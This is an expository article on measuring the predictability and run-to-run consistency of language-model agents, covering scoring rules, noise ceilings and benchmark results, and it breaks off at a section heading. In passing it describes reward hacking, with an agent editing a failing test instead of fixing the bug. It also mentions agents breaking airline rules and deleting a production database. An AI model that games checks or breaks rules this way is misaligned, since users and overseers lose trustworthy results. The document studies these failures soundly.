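# Measuring how predictable language-model agents are

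## What it means for an agent to be predictable, and how predictions are scored

A language-model agent is a large language model (a neural network trained to continue text) that works on a task in several steps, using tools such as a file editor, a web browser or an airline's booking system. Its predictability is the extent to which a person or a program can tell in advance what it will do, or how well it will do it. Predictability matters most when an agent's actions take effect without anyone's approval, because nobody can then catch an unexpected failure.

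A model only writes text. A program around it, the scaffold, gives it the task, carries out the tool calls it writes, adds the results to the model's text and calls the model again until the task is finished or the loop reaches a limit. The agent is the model together with its scaffold, so the same model in another scaffold is a different agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent asked to add input validation to a login form. The agent may start by editing the check in the browser code on one attempt, and start with the server code or the tests on another. Each attempt is a run, and the sequence of actions and observations in it (files read, edits made, test results returned) is its trajectory. Two runs can end equally well even if their trajectories have little in common.

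### Predictable to whom, and about what

A claim that an agent is predictable is incomplete until it specifies who predicts, what they predict, what they know and how far ahead they look.

Zhou, Moreno-Casares and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish three kinds of predictor: people, the system itself, and an outside model, which may be a statistical model fitted to earlier results (an assessor) or another, prompted language model. They generally prefer outside predictors to self-estimates. A system's estimate of its own success usually requires running the system and draws only on what that system has seen, whereas an outside predictor lets users reject a task before the system attempts it.

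A prediction about an agent may target its success, how often it behaves in a certain way, its next action or its whole trajectory. Zhou and colleagues focus on measurable results such as correctness, safety or cost, which they call validity indicators. They argue that forecasting every step is impractical and often undesirable, since people want AI systems to produce things they could not have produced themselves. An agent's success can be easier to predict than its conduct, or harder. One can be confident that a strong chess engine will beat an amateur without being able to name its next move. A classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly predictable in its conduct, but predicting which inputs it will get wrong requires solving the classification problem oneself.

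An agent's predictability depends just as much on what the predictor knows. Zhou and colleagues imagine six self-driving cars with the same average performance, 62.5%. One car's results depend on how winding the road is, another's on fog, and two more on both; the last two show no simple pattern with either. All six are equally hard to forecast from the average alone, but an observer who also knows the road and the weather can forecast four of them quite well.

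Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour in one environment may not be enough to predict its choice in another. In their example, a medical AI picks one of two treatments, and the result also depends on the patient's blood pressure. The AI has learned the true effects in its training population, where treatment 1 gives the desired result in 60% of cases and treatment 0 in 40%. Then a second drug fixes every patient's blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models of the world that agree on everything anyone could observe in the original population. Under one model, treatment 1 would now work in 80% of cases and treatment 0 in 20%, while under the other, treatment 1 would work in 40% and treatment 0 in 80%. An observer who has only seen the AI treat the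 original population cannot tell which model it uses, and so cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

They call an agent weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. The medical AI is neither. The proof concerns an idealised agent that maximises expected utility according to its own model of the world. This is a generous assumption for a language-model agent, but dropping it would give the observer less information to predict from.

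The remaining term is the horizon, or how far ahead a forecast reaches. A forecast may concern the next action, how the current run ends, next month's failure rate, or the performance of a model that nobody has trained yet. Zhou and colleagues also separate predictors that work before the system runs from those that see its output first. Prediction is easier with the output in hand, but it comes too late for some uses. With agents, predictions can also be made during a run, when a monitor that has followed the first ten steps has evidence that wasn't available at the start.

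### The formal definition

Zhou and colleagues build all four terms into one definition. Let V be the result to be forecast, h the horizon, and H the history up to now (the tasks, systems and users, with earlier outputs and results). Let F_b be a family of predictors that fits within a budget b of computing power, memory, time and data. Each predictor p̂ in the family gives a probability distribution over V, and a scoring function S compares that distribution with the value v that actually occurs, with lower scores for better forecasts. The unpredictability Q of the system is then

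Q = min over p̂ in F_b of E[ S( p̂(V at time t+h | H up to time t), v ) ]

or, in words, the lowest expected loss that any predictor within the budget can reach. For an agent with no memory between tasks this becomes simpler: Q measures how hard it is, on average, to forecast the result from a description of the task, the agent and the user.

Under this definition, a system can become more predictable without changing if somebody finds a better way to forecast it. The definition also means that nobody observes Q directly. Experimenters try some predictors, and the lowest loss they find is, aside from sampling error, an upper bound on Q, because a better predictor may exist. An experiment that finds an agent unpredictable therefore shows only that the predictors it tested failed.

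Yan and Rahal (2024) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that statements about predictability depend entirely on the information available, and that in open, changing systems nobody can establish whether something is "predictable" at all. This is a good reason to avoid sweeping claims, but it applies less to comparisons, because one agent can still be easier to forecast than another when the predictor, information and tasks are the same.

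### Repeating oneself and being foreseen

Three imaginary agents show how far apart the senses of the word can lie.

Suppose that an agent makes each choice by combining a secret key with the text of its task in a pseudo-random function, a calculation whose results look like coin tosses to anyone without the key. Given the same task a hundred times, it takes the same steps a hundred times. Given a new task, it leaves an observer without the key no better off than guessing. Zhou and colleagues note that a deterministic system has zero unpredictability if the family F_b contains every computable function, and here one of those functions does have the key built in. They add that finding such a function may be intractable, and for an observer with any realistic budget this agent might as well be tossing coins. (The observer can of course write down the first run and use it to forecast the second.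 Repeatability helps when the same task comes back.)

Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin at the start of each run to choose between two ways of fixing a bug. Nobody, including the agent, can predict the choice in a single run at better than even odds. But anyone who knows about the coin knows that the long-run rate for each fix is exactly 50%. In 1,000 runs, the observed share will fall within about three percentage points of that rate 95% of the time.

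Self-forecasting is separate from both. If the coin-tossing agent reports 50% confidence in each fix before the toss, it forecasts its odds correctly, even though it doesn't reliably choose the same fix. Whether the agent with the key can forecast itself depends on whether the key is in text the model can read or in a part of the scaffold the model can't access.

The literature does not clearly distinguish these terms. Rabanser and colleagues treat consistency and predictability as separate dimensions of reliability, but they define predictability as whether a system can recognise when it is likely to fail. They measure it by asking the agent, after it has finished, how confident it is. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adopts much the same scheme. In Zhou and colleagues' terms, this is the special case in which the agent is the predictor and its own success is the target. Self-prediction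 is a clearer name, because an agent can be bad at predicting its own success even when its users have learned well when not to rely on it.

The remaining case is an agent that reliably does something nobody expected. For example, an agent told to make a failing test pass might edit the test whenever the bug is hard to fix. This is reward hacking, in which a system obtains its score without doing the work the score is meant to measure. Zhou and colleagues list unanticipated reward hacking among the failures that motivate their field. A one-line rule predicts what this agent will do, so Q is close to zero, even though nobody knew the rule before the first incident. The definition takes a minimum over all predictors within the resource limit, including those nobody has thought of, so it measures whether someone could have foreseen the behavior, even if nobody did. The gap between what could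 be predicted and what was predicted also affects experiments that fit a predictor to an agent's past runs, because the predictor can learn the behavior only after it appears in the data.

### Scoring a forecast

One failure does not refute a forecast that an agent has a 70% chance of success, so researchers score forecasts over many cases. The common measures assess different aspects of those forecasts.

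Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives tasks an 80% chance of success, the agent succeeds on about 80% of them. To compute the expected calibration error, researchers sort the forecasts into bins by stated probability, find the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the actual success rate, and average those gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in its bin. Rabanser and colleagues describe a hypothetical software team that lets a reviewing agent block any code change when it is more than 85% confident that the change has a bug. If the agent is right only 55% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, it will block many sound changes.

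Discrimination is how well the forecasts rank successes above failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher forecast, with ties counting as half. Random forecasts score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, a badly calibrated forecaster can still have a high AUROC, as *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) points out.

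The Brier score is sensitive to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability c and the outcome y, where y is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (c − y)²

Zero is perfect. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually holds. The reason takes one line of algebra. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs at a task, and the forecast is q, the expected score is

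p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² vanishes when the forecast equals the true rate. The term p(1 − p) stays whatever the forecaster does.

If an agent succeeds on 70% of its runs at some task, the best forecast for a single run is 0.7, which has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5 both score 0.25. A forecast of certain success scores 0.30, even though it is right 70% of the time and no forecaster could be right more often. So even a predictor that knows the agent's exact odds gets a score on single runs that looks mediocre. If the target is the success rate instead, the same predictor has zero error. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016) contrasts a die roll with the return of a comet to make the same point, that even a perfect prediction may yield only a probability for the individual case.

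The measures can disagree sharply. Suppose four forecasters predict the results of an agent that succeeds on 70 out of 100 tasks. The first two examples come from Rabanser and colleagues, and the rest follows from arithmetic.

| Forecast | Calibration error (0 is best) | AUROC (1 is best) | Brier score (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every task | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 95% on each success, 30% on each failure | 0.125 | 1 | 0.03 |
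| Half of those values: 47.5% and 15% | 0.41 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 100% on every task | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts are useless for deciding which tasks to hand over to the agent. The second and third have the same AUROC, but the third's forecasts imply about 38 successes instead of 70. The second has by far the best Brier score of the three.

The Brier score has its own weakness when used to compare weaker and stronger agents. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that a forecaster who gives every task the average success rate q gets a score of q(1 − q). That is 0.25 for an agent that succeeds half the time and 0.09 for one that succeeds nine times in ten, so the better agent appears more predictable even though the forecaster knows only each agent's average. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore also report Winkler's score, a rescaled version on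 which this constant forecast always gets 0 and a perfect forecast gets 1.

Published figures show how the base rate and the forecaster's information affect the Brier score for the same set of programs. Zhou and colleagues reproduce results for programs (not language models) that competed at navigation tasks in the AnimalAI Olympics. Always forecasting the more common result gave a Brier score of 0.453. Forecasting the overall success rate gave 0.248, which matches the formula (0.453 × 0.547). Using each program's own success rate lowered the score to 0.176, and a statistical model that also used each task's features reached 0.148.

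### The best score anyone could reach

Whether 0.148 is a good score depends on how much lower a score could go. The noise ceiling is the best score any predictor could reach, given the randomness in the agent and in the measurement, though for losses such as the Brier score it is actually a floor. *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, a paper on comparing models of brain activity, describes it as the performance of the true model that generated the data. Even that model would not score perfectly, because the data are noisy.

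Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of runs at every task. The best Brier score a forecaster can expect is then 0.21. Another agent might solve the same 70 tasks out of 100 every time and fail the other 30 every time. A forecaster who knows only this agent's average success rate also scores 0.21, but could score zero by learning which tasks it solves. Running each task several times distinguishes the two agents, which the score alone cannot do.

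*Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) defines a predictor's completeness as the reduction in error it achieves over a naive baseline, divided by the largest reduction achievable. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half its tasks and 50% of the time on the rest. Forecasting the 70% average for every task gives an expected squared error of 0.21. Forecasting each task's true rate gives 0.17, the average of 0.09 and 0.25, which is the lowest error achievable. A predictor with an error of 0.19 improves on the average forecast by only 0.02, but that is half of the possible reduction, so its completeness is 50%. An earlier paper, *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017), makes the general point that the same accuracy means different things in domains with different limits.

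The limit on prediction also depends on what the predictor can observe. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* defines irreducible error as the error that remains given the measured features, so measuring a new feature can lower it. Agents are easier to study in this respect than most social systems because a researcher can rerun one on exactly the same task. Nobody can predict the variation between such runs from the task description alone, but a predictor that also sees the first few steps of a run, for example, may do better.

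Measuring an agent's success rate from a limited number of runs adds noise. If the 70% agent's true success rate is exactly 0.7, an experimenter who runs it five times might observe 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Even a perfect forecast of the true rate then has an expected squared error of 0.21 / 5 = 0.042 against the observed rate. Reducing that error to 0.002 takes about a hundred runs, which is difficult for agents because their runs can be long and expensive. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times.

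To estimate the ceiling from the data, researchers often split the repeated trials for each question at random into two halves and measure how well the halves agree. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) does this for single answers rather than agent runs. It measures how much a model's results on each question shift when irrelevant text is added, using 20 trials with the text and 20 without. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the shifts measured from the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73. Each half contains only half the data, so the Spearman-Brown formula, ρ = 2r / (1 + r), is used to convert this to a reliability of about 0.84 for the full set. Even a perfect predictor of the true shifts would therefore correlate with the measured shifts at only √0.84, or about 0.92. The paper concludes that the near-zero correlations it found between different models were genuine, because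 this much sampling noise could not have reduced a substantial correlation to near zero.

Ceilings estimated in this way can be too high. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026), a study of which problems a model will improve on with further training, estimated ceilings of 0.89 and 0.90 for two base models. These fell to 0.80 and 0.84 when the two sides of the comparison no longer shared a measurement of the base model, presumably because shared noise had accounted for part of the original agreement.

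### Why predictability is neither competence nor safety

An agent that fails every task is perfectly predictable, so Zhou and colleagues treat predictability and performance as two goals to trade off. Pacchiardi and colleagues score a model and its predictor as a pair, by the share of tasks the pair can accept while keeping errors under a set limit. In the AnimalAI results, the entrant Sparklemotion was more accurate than Juohmaru but much harder to predict. The better choice depends on how bad it is to turn a task away.

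Predictability can make an agent safer because people can plan around failures they foresee. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare a car that always detects pedestrians by day and often misses them at night with a car that does better overall but fails at random. The first car is safer, but only if somebody takes over after dark, because a forecast prevents nothing unless someone acts on it. An agent may also be predictably harmful. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that conflict with what its user intends.

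They score safety separately, by how often an agent breaks a constraint and how severe the resulting harm is. They leave it out of their overall reliability average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time may cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. The Brier score also gives little weight to rare events. If an agent deletes a production database in 1% of its runs, a forecaster who correctly predicts a 1% chance each time has an expected score of 0.0099. A forecaster who calls the deletion impossible misses every deletion but has an expected score of 0.0100, which is almost as good.

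## Do repeated runs of the same task end the same way?

An agent that solves a task once may fail it on the next attempt, even with the same model, scaffold and instructions. The more often this happens, the harder it is to predict the outcome of a single run from the task description alone.

### Why runs differ

Part of the variation is deliberate. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software that runs the model draws one at random. Raising a setting called the temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance, and at temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token. Repeated runs usually differ even at temperature zero, although this rule should make them identical.

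The reason is that computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰, which comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. It shows that results vary in language models because the server handles a different number of requests together each time. This batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, and it affects how the processor splits up its sums. Many people instead assume that graphics processors add numbers in an unpredictable order because they do many calculations in parallel, but a processor that multiplies the same two matrices a thousand times gets exactly the same result each time. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first.

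LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also names varying batch sizes as the largest source of the problem in SGLang, a program for running language models. Using a deterministic version of SGLang, the developers trained Qwen3-8B twice and got identical training curves. So this part of the variation can be removed, but according to Thinking Machines, nearly all language-model services still have it.

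One changed token can alter everything an agent does afterwards, because the model reads its own earlier text and the results of its tool calls. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compares pairs of runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks in which an agent must resolve a reported issue in an open-source project and automated tests check the result. One task concerned the Paginator class in the web framework Django. Two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with a plan to search for the class and the other with a plan to check the Django source code. In one run, the first tool call searched a single file, which led to a patch in the wrong place that broke the program. In the other, it searched a whole directory, which led to a correct fix.

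Repeated runs of the same task diverge early. For the coding model DeepSWE-preview, the median pair of runs first differed at token 5 at temperature 1, and at token 56 at temperature 0. Bjarnason and colleagues expect runs of longer tasks to vary more for this reason, though they did not compare tasks of different lengths.

Other variation comes from outside the model. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists ambiguous task descriptions, tool errors, slow or overloaded web services, rules for retries and timeouts, and scoring programs that accept approximate matches. In the paper's experiments, a query that took more than 120 seconds counted as wrong, so a slow connection could turn a success into a failure. In customer-service tests, a simulated user adds more variation, because the agent has to respond to whatever that user writes in each run.

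### How far a benchmark score moves

Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs to find out how much variation between runs affects published scores, which are often based on one run per task. They tested three models with publicly available weights (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2), each in two scaffolds and at two temperatures, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks.

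The gap between a combination's best and worst score ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Devstral-2, for example, scored between 60.6% and 66.6% in one scaffold at temperature zero. Setting the temperature to zero never reduced the spread and sometimes increased it. If a new version scores two or three points higher on a single run, the gain may therefore be due to luck alone.

Running each agent repeatedly solves this. At the median observed standard deviation (1.5 points), about 9 full runs of each agent are enough to detect a true difference of 2 points with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference of 1 point takes 36 runs, because halving the difference quadruples the number needed. These figures apply to comparisons on the same 500 tasks. More runs don't reduce the uncertainty about whether the better agent would also do better on a new set of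 tasks.

### Success at least once and success every time

A spread of a few points makes agents look steadier than they are. Tasks that an agent gains from one run to the next offset tasks that it loses, so the total hardly moves while many individual results change. Two measures bring these changes out. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs at a task, and the runs are independent, then

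pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

With p = 0.7 and k = 3, pass@3 is 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973 and pass^3 is 0.7³ = 0.343. The agent nearly always succeeds at least once in three attempts, but it succeeds in all three only about a third of the time.

We can only estimate p from the observed success rate, and putting that estimate into these formulas makes pass^k too high on average. Bjarnason and colleagues use the standard correction. If c of m runs succeeded, the estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With 7 successes in 10 runs, 35 of the 120 possible groups of three contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.29, compared with 0.7^3 = 0.34 without the correction.

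They report these values for two agents, in percent. The last column is pass@5 minus pass^5, which is the chance that five runs of a task include both a success and a failure.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold | 34.4 | 52.9 | 15.5 | 37.4 |
| Devstral-2 in the nano-agent scaffold | 63.5 | 76.2 | 49.1 | 27.1 |

DeepSWE-preview solves about a third of the tasks in any one run, but fewer than half of those successes are on tasks it would solve five times in a row. If it had the same 34.4% chance of solving each task in every run, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 would be 0.5%. The real values are much closer together because the agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others.

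The right measure depends on what happens to failed runs. Pass@5 suits a programmer who can test five patches and keep one that works. Pass@1 suits a customer whose refund request gets only one attempt, and pass^k suits a company that needs the same request to succeed every time.

### Outcome consistency

Pass^k falls when an agent gets worse as well as when it gets less steady. Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure that gives full marks to an agent that always fails a task as well as to one that always solves it. Their outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

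C = (2p − 1)²

where p is again the success rate on the task. C is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. At p = 0.7 it is only 0.16, and at p = 0.9 it is 0.64. These low values make sense once one considers two runs of the same task. At p = 0.7 they end the same way with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, which is not much better than the 0.5 of a coin. C is twice this probability, minus one.

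An earlier preprint of the paper used a different formula, and Rabanser and colleagues thank readers for spotting a mistake in it. The formula divided the variance between runs by p(1 − p), the largest variance possible at success rate p. When each run can only succeed or fail, this ratio is the same whenever the runs disagree at all. A task with four successes in five runs would therefore have received the same score as a task with three.

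The corrected formula has a small-sample bias. An experimenter who runs each task K times has an observed success rate p̂, which varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/K. Squaring turns this variation into an upward error:

E[(2p̂ − 1)²] = (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

An agent whose outcome on every task is a coin toss has a true score of 0. With five runs per task, its measured score averages 0.2, because five runs cannot split evenly and sometimes all end the same way. An agent with p = 0.7 has a true score of 0.16, but its measured score averages about 0.33.

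The bias is easy to remove, since 4p(1 − p) equals 1 − C. The expected score is C + (1 − C)/K, and solving for C gives

C = (K × observed score − 1) / (K − 1)

An observed score of 0.6 from five runs thus corresponds to a true value of about 0.5. If two agents have the same number of runs, the bias doesn't change which one scores higher on average, but it shrinks the difference between them, by a fifth with five runs each. It also makes the same agent look better with five runs than with fifty.

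### Separating hard tasks from erratic agents

Mustahsan and colleagues borrow a different measure from psychology and medicine, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It splits the total variance in results into a part that comes from differences between tasks, σ_b², and a part that comes from differences between runs of the same task, σ_w²:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

The agent in the earlier example succeeds 90% of the time on half its tasks and 50% of the time on the rest. Each task's success rate is 0.2 away from the average of 0.7, so σ_b² is 0.04. The variance between runs is 0.17, which is also the lowest Brier score anyone can expect when forecasting this agent. The ICC is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.17), or about 0.19.

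The total variance, 0.21, is the expected score of a forecaster who knows only the average success rate. The ICC is therefore the largest share of error that this forecaster could remove by learning which tasks are hard for the agent. Outcome consistency instead measures how much uncertainty remains after all the differences between tasks are known.

Outcome consistency and ICC can disagree completely. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task has an outcome consistency of 0.96 and an ICC of 0. Mustahsan and colleagues treat ICC values below 0.5 as poor and values of 0.75 or higher as good, but they acknowledge that a low ICC can result from either an erratic agent or tasks of similar difficulty.

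The main experiment used GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files and calculations, at three levels of difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, were each run 64 times on every question. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the ICC rose from 0.561 to 0.774 on the easiest level, from 0.662 to 0.745 on the middle level, and from 0.304 to 0.629 on the hardest. Accuracy on the hardest level rose from 6.6% to 44.2%. On FRAMES, which tests whether models can find and combine facts from several documents, the ICC ranged from about 0.50 to 0.71 across models.

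Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 is more consistent as well as more capable. On the hardest level, however, GPT-4o has the higher outcome consistency, at about 0.83 to GPT-5's 0.63 when calculated from their figures. GPT-4o scores higher because it fails 93% of the time, so its repeated runs usually end the same way. The ICC correctly shows that GPT-5's successes depend more on the question and less on luck, but the result of a single run at this level is easier to predict for GPT-4o, because it will probably fail.

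They also advise people to trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises too. This seems too strict. An agent that went from 50% to 99% on every task would clearly have improved, but its ICC would be zero both before and after.

Their analysis of how to divide a fixed number of runs between tasks and repetitions is more useful. With n tasks and T runs of each, the variance of the estimated average accuracy is σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT). If the total is set at 400 runs, the second term is fixed, and using more tasks shrinks the first. When σ_b² is five times σ_w², running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks forty times each. This favours many tasks with few repetitions, which helps explain why benchmarks have usually run each task once, but a single run per task gives no information about consistency. Mustahsan and colleagues found that the ICC stabilised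 after 8 to 16 runs on structured tasks and needed at least 32 on complex ones.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues made the broadest comparison of these properties. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on the 165 public validation tasks of GAIA and on τ-bench. In τ-bench an agent acts for an airline, talks with a simulated customer, and changes bookings in a database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the comparison used the remaining 26. Each agent attempted each task five times, at a temperature of zero unless it used a reasoning model. Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer, and their providers don't let users set the temperature.

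They computed twelve metrics in four groups. All run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Group | Metric | What it compares or counts |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure across runs, by the formula above |
| | Action types | How often each kind of action occurs in different runs |
| | Action order | The order of the actions in different runs |
| | Resources | Variation in cost, time and number of calls |
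| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with simulated tool failures, relative to normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats and parameter names, relative to normal |
| | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions, relative to normal |
| Predictability (self-prediction) | Calibration | The agent's stated confidence against its success rate |
| | Discrimination | AUROC of that confidence |
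| | Brier score | Squared error of that confidence, reversed |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How bad the violations are when they occur |

Over two years, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability, which excludes safety, improved only slightly. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the fixed tools and rules of τ-bench may make consistent behaviour easier than the open web does, but they don't rule out other explanations.

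Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones did not reliably do better on both benchmarks. The small-sample bias strengthens this finding, because five runs overstate an erratic agent's consistency. Comparisons between individual models on τ-bench are less certain, because with only 26 tasks, a single task that changes from five successes to three lowers the score by almost 0.04.

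Agents chose similar types of action from run to run, but the order of those actions varied more. Costs also varied widely between runs of the same task, especially on GAIA, and became less predictable on harder tasks. Many Claude and Gemini models took far more actions on hard tasks. The consistency of outcomes mostly rose or fell steadily with difficulty, depending on the model, rather than being lowest on tasks of medium difficulty, as one might expect if easy tasks were always solved and hard ones always failed. Some models were more consistent on the hardest tasks, probably because they failed them every time.

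Rewording the instructions caused more trouble than technical faults did. GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments, while keeping the meaning. Most of the best models handled the rewording well on τ-bench, but several lost considerable accuracy on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues explain that τ-bench tasks allow few valid sequences of tool calls, whereas a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead to an entirely different search.

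Nearly all models scored close to the maximum when faults occurred, but the test may have been mild. It injected a fault into 20% of calls. In the published pseudocode, the testing program retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries. An agent would therefore see an error in only about 2% of its calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

For self-prediction, the agent saw its full history and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Recent models, especially Claude models, were much better calibrated than early ones. They were still overconfident on τ-bench, while Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model consistently underconfident on GAIA. Discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, improved on τ-bench but stagnated or declined on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, it improved from a low base. For most models, keeping only high-confidence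 answers worked no better than keeping answers at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Recent models can therefore estimate how often they succeed without being able to tell which of their answers are wrong.

Calibration on τ-bench improved markedly when the 24 faulty tasks were left out, so part of the measured overconfidence came from the benchmark itself. An agent that solves a task correctly and says so looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Outcome consistency did not reliably improve. When the answer key is wrong, the same correct answer can fail on every run, so the runs still agree.

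Safety also improved, with the newest models breaking fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violations were wrong charges or refunds. Another language model judged the violations, so its errors affect the result.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, although the larger ones were better calibrated, more robust and safer. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they know more ways to solve a task, but the researchers did not test this. A small model can also get a high consistency score by failing the same tasks every time, since consistency depends on accuracy. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but they were not significantly more consistent on τ-bench.

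### Two objections to measuring consistency

Reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy, even as models become more capable, because two agents with the same accuracy can differ in how consistently they fail the same tasks. When an agent always fails the same tasks, developers can find and fix the cause or keep those tasks away from it, which they can't do if the failures change from run to run. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent with perfect accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, but they consider this irrelevant in practice because agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder ones. How far accuracy and consistency diverge among real models has to be measured.

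The other objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues agree, citing a brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time. An agent that always follows the same path may also cope less well with an unexpected obstacle. They say users should weight the metrics according to their purpose, or leave some out.

Lowering the temperature to reduce randomness can also reduce an agent's accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues warn that their use of temperature zero may overstate the reliability of agents that need some randomness to reach their best accuracy. DeepSWE-preview is such an agent. Bjarnason and colleagues found that, in the nano-agent scaffold, it solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of 1 and only 20.4% at zero, while its overall score varied just as much from run to run at either setting.

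## Do repeated runs take the same steps?

Runs that end the same way can still take different steps. Rabanser and colleagues found that the order of actions varies more between runs than the types of actions do. Two runs that are identical by one measure can be completely different by another.

### Comparing two trajectories

Suppose an office assistant has to arrange a meeting that a client, Dana, has requested by email. Two runs go as follows.

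| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the inbox for "Dana" | Look up Dana's contact details |
| 2 | Look up Dana's contact details | Check the calendar for 4 March |
| 3 | Check the calendar for 4 March | Search the inbox for "Dana" |
| 4 | Create an event on 4 March at 15:00 | Create an event on 4 March at 15:00 |
| 5 | Email Dana: "See you at three" | Email Dana: "We meet at 3 pm" |

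The simplest measure is the number of distinct action sequences. Runs A and B share some steps, but they count as two sequences, the same as if they shared none.

Edit distance accounts for partial agreement. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other. Deleting the inbox search from the start of run A and inserting it after the calendar check turns run A into run B, so the distance is 2. Yagubyan (*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, 2026) divides the distance by the length of the longer run and subtracts the result from 1, which gives a similarity of 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

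A third measure ignores order and compares how often each tool occurs. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, use the Jensen-Shannon divergence for this. If P and Q are the shares of each tool in the two runs, and M is the average of P and Q, then

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The divergence is 0 when two runs use each tool in the same proportion and 1 when they have no tool in common. Runs A and B use each of the five tools once, so their divergence is 0. If run B had checked the calendar twice and never searched the inbox, the divergence would be about 0.12.

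The fourth measure compares arguments, the values the agent passes to a tool, such as a date or a recipient. Yagubyan compares the calls at the same step in both runs and divides the number of arguments they share by the number of distinct arguments across both. The runs call different tools in steps 1 to 3, so those steps score 0, and step 4 scores 1. The emails in step 5 have the same recipient but different texts, so they share one of three distinct arguments and score 1/3. The average is 0.27. It would be 0.87 if each call were compared with the call to the same tool in the other run, wherever that call occurs.

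Matching calls by position is questionable because once two runs diverge, the agent no longer faces the same choice at the same step. *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares actions only where runs reach the same state, meaning the same surroundings and the same relevant information. Runs A and B start in the same state but choose different actions. They reach the same state again after step 3, when both have done the same three lookups, and from there they call the same tools.

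Ma and colleagues describe ten successful runs in which an agent put a saltshaker on a cabinet in ALFWorld, a text-based household game. The agent began by looking around in five runs and went straight to a countertop in the other five. In all ten, it later reached the same second countertop and took identical actions from there.

### Ten attempts at the same question

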